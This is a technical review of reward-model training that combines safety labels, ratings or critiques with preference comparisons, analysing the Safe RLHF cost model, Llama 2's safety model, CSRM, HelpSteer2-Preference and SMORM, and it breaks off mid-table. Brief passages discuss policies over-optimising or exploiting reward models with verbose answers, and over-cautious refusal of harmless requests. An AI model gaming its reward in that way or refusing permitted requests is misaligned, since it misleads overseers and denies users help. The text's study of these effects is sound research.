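Pairs in which the labels and the preference don't conflict can be a small minority. Meta's annotators compared pairs of responses to train the safety reward model for Llama 2, released in 2023. Only 18 per cent of the pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. Both responses were safe in 47 per cent and unsafe in 35 per cent. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

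### A cost model with a safety boundary

*Safe RLHF* describes a single-score model of this kind, the cost model, in which a higher score means a more harmful response. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness. For a pair in which y_h is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

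$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The three terms have equal weight.

The two label terms are ordinary classification losses, but they are also Bradley-Terry losses. Imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and set its cost to 0. The Bradley-Terry probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is

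$$\sigma\big(C(y) - C(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y)\big).$$

Labelling y harmful is equivalent to choosing y over y₀ as the more harmful response, which gives a loss of −log σ(C(y)). Labelling y safe is equivalent to choosing y₀, which gives a loss of −log σ(−C(y)). Both losses can be written as −log σ(s·C(y)), where s is +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a safe one. No actual text is needed for y₀, because the formula uses only its cost.

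This imaginary response also sets the offset of each prompt's costs, which comparisons within a prompt can't determine. Each prompt has its own boundary response with a cost of 0, so costs for different prompts are measured from the same zero point.

Take two harmful responses with costs of 2 and 1, which the model has in the right order. Each term pushes on a cost with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome:

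| | Response with cost 2 | Response with cost 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label terms | +0.12 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Ranking term | +0.27 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Total | +0.39 | 0 | +0.39 |

The label terms push harder on the response nearer the boundary, so on their own they would narrow the gap between the two costs, but the ranking term more than makes up for this. For the less harmful response, the label and ranking terms cancel because its cost is halfway between the boundary and the other response's cost. They always balance at this point, so in a pair like this the ranking term can't push the less harmful response across the boundary.

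The cost model started from LLaMA-7B, a general pretrained model, with a new random head. The researchers trained it in three rounds, each with new data:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, per cent | 74.5 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| Classification accuracy, per cent | 95.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 |

Classification accuracy fell by 11 points in the second round, when the researchers began adding prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The test data changed along with the training data, so the drop probably came from harder test cases rather than forgetting.

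The ranking accuracies are better than they look, because annotators agreed with one another on only 66.5 per cent of safety judgements. If that figure refers to comparisons, disagreement alone limits any model's accuracy to about 79 per cent. But *Safe RLHF* gives no ranking accuracy for a cost model trained without the labels, so these results don't show whether the labels improved or worsened the ranking.

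### A retest with a very different result

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports much worse classification from the same cost model. On 1,000 responses from the original project's test data, the model correctly classified all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for labelling every response unsafe.

The paper proposes a competing classifier trained on labels alone. After training on the original project's training data, it correctly classified 444 of the safe responses and 526 of the unsafe ones. It started from a different model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and training updated only the last six layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

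The retest is also hard to reconcile with the original accuracies of 84.5 to 95.6 per cent. A different checkpoint, input format or threshold could explain the gap. All 44 responses that the cost model passed were safe, which is consistent with a model that orders responses well but has its zero point in the wrong place. In that case, a new threshold would correct most of the errors. An AUC could show whether the model orders responses well, which counts at a single threshold can't.

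*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the ranking term can cause a safe response to be scored as unsafe. A prompt with K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the comparisons should increasingly outweigh the labels as K grows. In the paper's toy case, a safe response is compared with an even safer one whose cost is −0.9. The paper calculates that with about five responses, the ranking term raises the first response's cost to 0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

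This argument doesn't apply to the loss given in *Safe RLHF*, which counts the labels of both responses in every comparison. A response that appears in four comparisons therefore has its label counted four times. In the toy case, the safe response then settles at −0.45, halfway between the boundary and its competitor, however many comparisons there are. A developer who counted each label only once would still have the problem.

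The two papers also disagree about which cost model makes the policy safer. *Safe RLHF* found that using a plain safety classifier's raw scores as the cost was much less effective at making the policy harmless than using the joint cost model. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replacing the joint cost model with the label-only classifier, while training the policy in the same way, raised the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe from 64.0 to 75.3 per cent, and the share judged both safe and helpful from 59.2 to 65.6 per cent.

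Each result favours its authors' own model. In the second experiment, the classifier also had an advantage because its training data came from the same curated collection as the evaluation prompts. Neither experiment is good evidence for or against joint training in general.

### Adding labels to Llama 2's safety model

Meta ran a more direct test on Llama 2's safety reward model. It trained one version on comparisons alone and another with an added loss on the safety labels, then tested both on its own safety comparisons:

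| | Comparisons only, per cent | With the label loss, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, all pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Safe response preferred to unsafe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Both responses safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Both responses unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Recall of unsafe responses at threshold zero | 73.0 | 90.4 |

Preference accuracy rose slightly for every type of pair, including those on which the two losses partly conflict. If the test pairs had the same mix as Meta's safety data, about half of the overall gain came from pairs in which both responses were safe, where the labels don't show which response is better. Because the gain is small and Meta gives no margin of error, the safest reading is that the labels didn't lower preference accuracy.

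Recall rose much more. With comparisons alone, the recall of 73 per cent depended partly on where the scores happened to fall relative to zero. The label loss ties zero to the safety boundary. The model's ability to rank a safe response above an unsafe one to the same prompt hardly changed, which suggests that much of the gain came from moving scores rather than from recognising more harm. A model can also raise its recall by flagging more responses, both safe and unsafe, and Meta doesn't report how many safe responses each version flagged.

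### A reward model with changeable rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of joint training found so far. Its configurable safety reward model (CSRM) takes written rules and a conversation as input and evaluates the last response against those rules. For example, a game developer's rules might allow blood and dead bodies but forbid severed limbs. The developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

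CSRM has no new head. It keeps the language model's own output layer and takes as its score the log odds of the word "safe" against "unsafe":

$$s(r, p) = \log \frac{\pi(\text{safe} \mid r, p)}{\pi(\text{unsafe} \mid r, p)},$$

where r is the response, with its conversation, and p is the set of rules. The classification loss is the negative log probability of the correct word. As long as other words have negligible probability, this is −log σ(s) for a safe response and −log σ(−s) for an unsafe one, the same label terms as in the cost model with the sign reversed.

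The ranking loss mostly compares one response under two sets of rules, instead of two responses to one prompt. The response should look safer under the more lenient rules:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(r, p_{\text{lenient}}) - s(r, p_{\text{strict}}) - m\big).$$

The margin m is the score gap at which the model gives the right order a probability of one half. It is zero in the main experiments. The paper's formula swaps the strict and lenient scores, which is presumably an error, since it would train the model to favor the wrong order. A weight of 0.1 balances the two losses.

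### Where the training pairs come from

Jiang and colleagues trained CSRM from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one pass over about 643,000 labelled examples and 281,000 pairs. About 83,000 of the pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset that came out of the work on cost models. The other 198,000 are severity pairs, which no human annotated. Each shows the same response under a strict and a lenient version of a rule.

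Jiang and colleagues made the severity pairs by having a language model list the kinds of violation within a category, such as violence, and sort them by severity. The model then wrote a series of rules, each forbidding the worst few kinds and allowing the rest. Language models often write such rules badly, so the researchers tested each pair with a safety classifier. They kept a pair only if they could be 95 per cent confident that the stricter rule catches more than 95 per cent of the conversations that the lenient rule catches. This requires at least 59 conversations caught by the lenient rule, even if the stricter rule catches all of them.

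The test checks only that one rule is at least as strict as the other, so two identical rules would pass. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the surviving pairs by hand, and their judgements matched the intended order 85 per cent of the time.

They also created 260,000 labelled examples with invented rules. For each conversation, a language model proposed one rule that the response would break and one that it would not. The researchers added these to the existing rules or left them out, dropped some existing rules at random, and relabelled the response to match the resulting rules. The same response could therefore be labelled safe in one example and unsafe in another.

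### Classification and ranking results

The first table gives F1 scores on four classification tests. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix use familiar safety categories and supplied much of CSRM's training data. CoSApien and DynaBench test the model on rules it did not see in training.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.734 |
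| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.839 | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.869 | 0.382 |
| CSRM without severity pairs or invented rules | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.824 | 0.668 |
| CSRM with severity pairs only | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| Full CSRM | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 |

The second table shows how often each model ordered pairs correctly. The PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two responses, and the other two sets are severity pairs.

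| Model | BeaverTails severity pairs | WildGuardMix severity pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.642 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.651 | 0.532 | 0.594 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| CSRM without severity pairs or invented rules | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.661 |
| CSRM with severity pairs only | 0.762 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| Full CSRM | 0.782 | 0.648 | 0.763 |

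Llama Guard 3, Meta's off-the-shelf safety classifier, classified well but ranked poorly. Its F1 on WildGuardMix was 0.950, but it ordered only 53.2 per cent of that dataset's severity pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The severity pairs are an unfair test in one respect, because the model was trained with a fixed set of rules. But it also ordered only 59.4 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly, and those pairs don't depend on changes to the rules.

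Adding severity pairs to CSRM's training improved ranking without harming classification on familiar rules. On BeaverTails, ranking accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.762 and F1 from 0.898 to 0.910. Part of the ranking gain arose because the same procedure generated the training and test pairs. The rise in ranking accuracy from 0.661 to 0.766 on PKU-SafeRLHF is more impressive, since learning from changes to the rules evidently helped the model compare responses.

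The paper's description implies that the version without severity pairs was still trained on the 83,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. If so, it learned surprisingly little from them, since its accuracy on that dataset was only two points higher than the untrained Llama model's.

The invented rules improved classification most under unfamiliar rules, raising F1 on CoSApien from 0.815 to 0.946, and left ranking almost unchanged. Classification under familiar rules got slightly worse, though the decline doesn't show up in F1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, fell from 0.980 to 0.965 on BeaverTails and from 0.985 to 0.951 on WildGuardMix.

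Jiang and colleagues' figures suggest that the invented rules usually improved calibration more than the severity pairs did, although they credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement. On BeaverTails, severity pairs lowered the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.049, and invented rules then lowered it to 0.017. The pattern was similar on CoSApien. The severity pairs helped more only on WildGuardMix, where the invented rules made calibration slightly worse.

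CSRM also did better than the other models at not mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues took prompts from two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, and put "Sure." in front of each to imitate a compliant answer. CSRM had an F1 of 0.941 on XSTest and 0.831 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.905 and 0.630 for the Llama model it started from.

However, CSRM didn't follow the written rules completely. On BeaverTails responses that broke a single rule, it flagged 84 per cent with the rule in place, about 72 per cent with the rule deleted, and about 14 per cent with the rule replaced by explicit permission. A developer who wants to allow something therefore has to permit it explicitly, because the model otherwise applies the safety norms it learned from its labels.

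### What happens when the ranking term pushes harder

An experiment with the margin m gives the clearest sign of conflict between the two losses. Jiang and colleagues retrained the whole system on a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, with three margins:

| Margin | BeaverTails F1 | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.890 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.757 | 0.145 |

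A larger margin strengthens the ranking term at any given gap. In the earlier example with costs of 2 and 1, the ranking term pushed the less harmful response towards the safe side with a force of 0.27, and the label term pushed back with equal force. A margin of 1 would raise the ranking force to 0.5, so the response would start to move towards the wrong side of the boundary. CSRM compares rules rather than responses, but the forces on its scores have the same form.

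Classification performance fell mostly under unfamiliar rules. Between margins of 0 and 0.5, F1 on CoSApien fell by nearly five points while results on BeaverTails barely changed, so a developer who tested only on BeaverTails would have missed the drop.

None of these ablations compares joint with sequential training. They vary the training data or the size of the gap used in the ranking loss, but always mix labels and pairs from the start. Training the same Llama model first on the 643,000 labelled examples and then on the 281,000 pairs would provide that comparison. The CSRM results show that one network can learn both tasks well, but not that learning them together is better than learning them in turn.

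### Policies trained with CSRM

Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM to train policies for five sets of CoSApien rules, including those for an Arab book publisher, a film production company and a public prosecutor. They started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training. The reward for each response was its safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score from a separate model, so a response had to score well on both to earn a high reward.

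The researchers trained policies in two ways. In reward distillation, the original policy generated 100 responses to each prompt. The researchers randomly paired the five highest-reward responses with the five lowest-reward ones, then trained the policy so that its relative preference for each response matched the ratio of the rewards. The other method, REINFORCE++, works like PPO, generating new responses during training, but doesn't need a value function.

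For comparison, they repeated the training with safety scores from Llama Guard 3 and from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The results in this table are averages over the five sets of rules. The combined score is based on the product of safety and helpfulness.

| Method | Source of safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
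| Reward distillation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| Reward distillation | CSRM | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| REINFORCE++ | Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| REINFORCE++ | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE++ | CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM had the best combined score for all five sets of rules with both methods. With REINFORCE++, however, its policies were less safe than those trained with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on every set, and its advantage came entirely from helpfulness. For the Arab publisher, safety was 0.77 with CSRM and 0.92 with the Llama model. Jiang and colleagues interpret the Llama-trained policies as too cautious, but a developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than an unhelpful one might still prefer them.

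The balance depends partly on tuning. Jiang and colleagues rescaled CSRM's safety scores to give safety more or less weight, though only for the Arab publisher's rules, one of the five sets. At every setting they tried, the resulting policies had a better trade-off than those trained with the other models.

These differences come from small tests, with only 40 prompts per set of rules in the original benchmark. The REINFORCE++ results for Llama Guard 3 are identical to three decimal places for game development and language learning, which looks like a copying error. Jiang and colleagues did not look specifically for over-optimisation, such as responses that follow the rules literally but defeat their purpose.

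The policy results also don't isolate the benefit of joint training. The comparison models, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are off-the-shelf models that never trained on CSRM's data. The reduced versions of CSRM would have been more informative comparisons, but Jiang and colleagues did not train policies with them. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the ranking loss and how much from the 643,000 safety labels.

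## Whether labels and ratings improve preference accuracy

The usual argument for adding labels or ratings is that a model that can already judge quality will learn people's preferences better. This assumes that they contain information the comparisons lack, and that the features a model learns from the labels or ratings also help it predict people's choices.

The first premise can fail even if every label is correct. Suppose every comparison pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, and people always choose the safe one. Labelling the same responses sets the zero point of the scores but adds no information about which response in a pair people prefer.

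The second premise can fail even if the labels are informative. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much people value brevity. The comparisons give an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1. The ratings give an independent estimate with the same variance, but it is off by b on average because the raters answered a slightly different question. Averaging the two gives an expected squared error of 0.5 + b²/4, so the ratings help only if b is below about 1.4. At b = 2 the error is 1.5, compared with 1 for the comparisons alone. Collecting more comparisons reduces their variance but not b, so ratings that help a small preference dataset can harm a large one if their weight stays the same.

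### Ratings first, then comparisons

Ratings and comparisons usually cover different responses, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by collecting both for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better (a strength of 1, 2 or 3). Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much left 6,766 for training.

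The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with the direction and strength of annotators' preference between them. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the ratings did not.

Wang and colleagues trained one model on the ratings alone, by regression: a linear head predicts the helpfulness rating and training minimises the squared error. They also trained Bradley-Terry models with three losses. With Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m for the strength of the preference, these are

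$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The first is the ordinary loss. The second, the margin loss, keeps pushing until the gap is well above m. The third is their own scaled loss, which has the same effect as including a pair m times in the training data. For a pair with a strength of 3, the losses push the scores apart with these forces:

| Current gap Δ | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
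|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss changes the model a lot when the model gets a strong preference backwards, and little once the model clearly ranks the pair correctly. Wang and colleagues also expect it to tolerate annotation errors better, since people rarely make mistakes about which response is much better.

They trained each Bradley-Terry model twice, once starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and once from the helpfulness regression, which was built on Llama. The table gives RewardBench scores, which are the average accuracy across four categories with 2,985 tasks in total. The regression alone scored 93.0.

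| Loss | Started from Llama | Started from the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Starting from the regression model added between 1.0 and 1.5 points with every loss, and this consistency is more convincing than any single gap. But only the scaled version beat the regression model itself, and by just 0.7 points.

A gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence of a real difference. With 2,985 tasks, the standard error of a score near 93.7 is about 0.4 points even if every task counts equally. The two models answered the same tasks, so the difference between their scores may be more certain than this suggests, but Wang and colleagues give no error bars. They also tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints for each, and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score. After publication they learned that 42 of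 their training prompts partly overlapped with RewardBench's. Retraining without those prompts gave 93.3, which is only 0.3 points above the original regression.

When Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than the regression. Training again on the same information evidently did not help, so the earlier gain probably came from new information in the comparisons. They also reversed the order, training on comparisons first and ratings second, and got 92.2, worse than ratings alone. They attribute this to a mismatch in scale. Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, so the squared error against ratings of 0 to 4 was very large at first. A new head might have avoided this, so the result is weak evidence about which order is better for the backbone.

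The sequential model also stopped producing ratings. Its best version's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected. Wang and colleagues don't test whether a new head could recover the helpfulness ratings.

The best version scored 94.1. The researchers moved the regression's weights by nearly 30 different distances, and the best was about one and a half times as far as preference training had moved them. With PPO, a policy trained on this reward model scored 58.6 on Arena Hard, compared with 49.3 for a policy trained on an earlier ratings-only reward model. Arena Hard uses GPT-4 to judge responses to difficult prompts. The earlier reward model was built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, so the order of training is only one possible reason for the difference.

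### Ratings and comparisons together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both at once. Their model, SMORM, has two linear heads on a shared backbone, one for preferences and one for ratings of several attributes. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(w \cdot (f_c - f_r)\big) + \|V f_m - a\|^2,$$

where f_c and f_r are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, f_m the features of a rated response, a its ratings, and w and V the weights of the two heads. The rated responses needn't appear in any comparison.

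Zhang and colleagues begin their theoretical argument by using errors in scores to bound errors in preferences. If each response has a true score, and the model's scores for responses A and B are off by e_A and e_B, then the predicted preference probability is off by at most |e_A − e_B|/4, because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4. They then limit this error to √(2·MSE)/4, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores.

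That last step fails when the two errors have opposite signs. If the true scores are equal and the errors are +1 and −1, the model gives A a preference probability of 0.88 instead of 0.5. This error of 0.38 exceeds the supposed limit of 0.35. The argument still works with a looser limit of √MSE/2, which always holds and is 0.5 here.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the result as a limit on misordered pairs, which is a different quantity. If the true gap is 0.1 and the predicted gap is −0.1, the probability is off by only 0.05, but the order is wrong. A model misorders a pair with a true gap of d only if the errors in its two scores differ by at least d, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order is at most 4·MSE/d². With an MSE of 0.25, at most a quarter of the pairs with a gap of 2 are misordered, but the bound guarantees nothing for pairs with a gap of 1. Accurate scores therefore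 guarantee the least for close pairs, where reward models most need improvement.

Zhang and colleagues then show that joint training lowers the MSE. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The ratings can only add information, so with enough data the estimated parameters, and hence the scores, vary less.

This proof assumes most of what is in dispute, namely that one set of backbone parameters is ideal for both tasks, that the ratings are positively correlated with the preferences, and that any systematic error vanishes with enough data and a large enough model. In the brevity example, the last assumption amounts to setting b to zero. In their own experiments, the benefit disappeared when they gave the rating loss ten times its usual weight, and the preference head did slightly worse than a model trained on comparisons alone.

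### Results on unfamiliar data

Zhang and colleagues tested the preference head on the same three datasets used to test GRM, the reward model with a language-loss regulariser. They used Gemma 2B and added HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses to the comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The last two columns are out-of-distribution tests, and all figures are preference accuracies in per cent.

| Comparisons | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
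|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Comparisons only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Joint | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Comparisons only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Joint | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

The joint model scored higher on every result, by almost ten points in one case, but it was also trained on 20,000 carefully rated responses that the other model did not have. The table therefore can't separate the effect of joint training from that of the additional data. The advantage over GRM is also less clear than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues list GRM at 75.1 per cent on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 comparisons, but GRM's own paper reports 78.7 for its best version, which used no ratings and beats the joint model's 77.4.

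A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing methods on the same data. Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset annotated by GPT-4, into comparisons and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. The model scored 52.9 on RewardBench when trained on the comparisons alone and 56.4 when also trained on the original ratings. They repeated this with HelpSteer2, where a model trained on the ratings alone scored 51.3 and the rating head of a model trained on both scored 56.8. Training on both seems to have helped without any new annotation, whereas converted ratings did not improve Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model. But all four scores are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so I would not rely on this result.

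The rating head gained even more than the preference head. On Mistral 7B with 40,000 comparisons, its RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. This score measures how well the average of the predicted ratings ranks responses, not how close each rating is to the human one. The theory predicts a lower rating error, but the paper doesn't report that error, so there is no direct evidence that the model retains its ability to predict ratings.

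### Policies trained on the joint model

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare their answers to 500 prompts. When the reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons, the policy trained with the joint model's preference head beat the policy trained with the comparisons-only model 75.7 per cent of the time and lost 23.8 per cent. It beat the GRM policy 69.5 per cent of the time. With 400,000 comparisons and ratings from UltraFeedback, the corresponding win rates were 71.3 and 65.7 per cent.

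They also trained reward models on about 80,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork and tested policies on prompts from a different source, Unified-Feedback. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. In best-of-n sampling, quality by this measure fell as n grew with GRM but kept rising with the joint model. When they built the reward models on Mistral 7B instead of Gemma 2B, neither the comparisons-only model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation, although the joint model still gave better results.

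To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues tracked five attributes of the responses during PPO. The policy trained with the comparisons-only model improved only in complexity and verbosity, and got worse in helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy trained with the joint model improved in all five. This fits the idea that ratings make a reward model harder to exploit with long answers. However, the joint model's rating head produced the measurements, and it shares a backbone with the reward that trained the second policy, so it could easily make the same errors.

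As in the GRM experiments, PPO had no KL penalty, which may exaggerate the joint model's advantage.

### Sequential against joint training

These two papers don't show whether it is better to train on ratings first or to mix them with the comparisons, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the mix and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on ratings first.

The sizes of the gains can't be fairly compared. On RewardBench, ratings added 1.0 point to Wang and colleagues' scaled 70-billion-parameter model, which already scored 92.7 without them. Joint training with 40,000 comparisons added 6.8 points to Gemma 2B and 9.3 to Mistral 7B, but these models started at 64.2 and 68.5 and so had far more room to improve. The data also differed. Wang and colleagues' comparisons came from the same annotators and responses as the ratings, whereas Zhang and colleagues added a carefully annotated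 dataset to a larger and more mixed one.

ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model built on Llama 3 8B, was trained in stages. Its developers took the backbone from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and trained a linear layer to predict ratings of 19 attributes. They then froze that layer and used comparisons to train a gating network, which sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. Preference training therefore can't make the predicted ratings less accurate. But if people's choices depend on something the 19 attributes don't cover, no weighting of them can fully capture those choices.

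ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues matched this score using 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 comparisons to train a joint model of the same size with a similar gating network. They report that ArmoRM used 585,400 rated responses and about a million comparisons, roughly sixteen times as much data in total. Joint training may not explain the whole difference, because their model started from the newer Llama 3.1 and the datasets differ in quality.

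### Training on written critiques

Labels can also be text. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image editing on human rankings and written critiques together. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 examples, given the images, the editing instruction and the score already assigned to the edit. The model learned to reproduce the critiques with a language head and to rank edits with a reward head. The two losses had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. After training, only the reward head is needed, so the model can score an image without generating text.

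The most useful part of the study is a set of controls that change the text but keep the images, rankings and reward-model design the same. The first column of numbers gives accuracy on EditReward-Bench, a test of preferences between edited images. The other columns show how much an image-editing policy trained on each reward model improved on two benchmarks.

| Text used in training | Accuracy, per cent | GEdit-Bench gain | ImageEdit-Bench gain |
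|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Critiques written without the score | 84.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Critiques written with the score | 85.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Critiques matched to the wrong images | 68.3 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

When the critiques were shuffled, so that these labels carried no information about their examples, accuracy was 11 points lower than with no text. This rules out the possibility that any text would have helped simply by keeping the language head in use.

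The results with captions cast doubt on the claim that accuracy improves because the model learns to judge quality. The captions described the images and the edit without saying whether the edit was good, yet they produced just over half of the gain in accuracy. GPT-5 scored 75.5 per cent on this benchmark, less than the reward model trained on rankings alone, but its critiques helped even when it wrote them without seeing the score. Much of what the rankings lacked may have been information about what the images contained.

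Yang and colleagues suggest that the text made the model use its features more fully. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the features spread across, rose from 47 without text to 79 with captions and 92 with critiques. They don't report effective rank for the shuffled critiques, which would have shown whether features can spread more widely without more accurate judgements. They also give no error bars for the accuracies and did not try training on the critiques first.

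### Pretraining on preferences

Developers can also teach a model to judge quality from comparisons that already exist online. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this as preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a training stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons, using votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverted edits on Wikipedia. The reward model then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

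Askell and colleagues found that the extra training stage on online comparisons transferred better when the model learned to classify text as good or bad than when it learned to rank. A plausible reason is that rankings of forum answers contain fine distinctions, such as what earns votes on a particular site, that the model later has to unlearn.

*WorldPM* (2025) scaled the idea up, training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. More data and larger models steadily improved detection of answers designed to look better than they are. On questions with objectively correct answers, only the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Fine-tuning on preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples gave better results when it started from the model pretrained on the forum comparisons, often by more than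 five per cent on individual tests. So general judgement seems to transfer, but mainly where people agree on what makes an answer good.

### Inherited value biases

Differences between base models survive preference training, as useful features do. Christian and colleagues found the same differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in their own models and in ten leading public ones, which developers had trained in various ways. They tested the public models with 54 wordings of the question about the greatest, or the worst, thing ever.

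For the positive questions, the ten highest-scoring words in Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none about personal achievement or freedom. In Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about personal achievement or freedom. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

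Christian and colleagues traced the main difference to the underlying language models. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probabilities to words about achievement, and Gemma 2 2B to words about relationships, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The bias was therefore present before the models were trained to follow instructions or score responses.

To find the largest differences between two language models, they scored each word by

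$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it. The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35, while one that goes from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing, even though its probability grew a thousandfold. Going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word in the vocabulary, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

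## Keeping the classifier and the preference model separate

A classifier keeps its classification ability if its weights stay fixed. A developer can train a separate preference model on comparisons and use both models to score each response during policy training. The hard part is then choosing a rule to combine the two scores into one reward.

### Four combination rules

Suppose the preference model rates a response's helpfulness h between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives the probability s that the response is safe. Four rules for combining them are:

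| Rule | Reward or objective |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | h + ws, where w is the weight on safety |
| Product | h × s |
| Gate | s if s is below 0.15, otherwise h |
| Constraint | Maximise h while keeping the cost at or below 0 |

The cost here is the log odds that the response is unsafe, log((1 − s)/s). It is 0 when the response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The next table applies the rules, with w = 1, to four answers to a risky question, from a detailed answer (A) to a near-refusal (D).

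| Response | h | s | Sum | Product | Gate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
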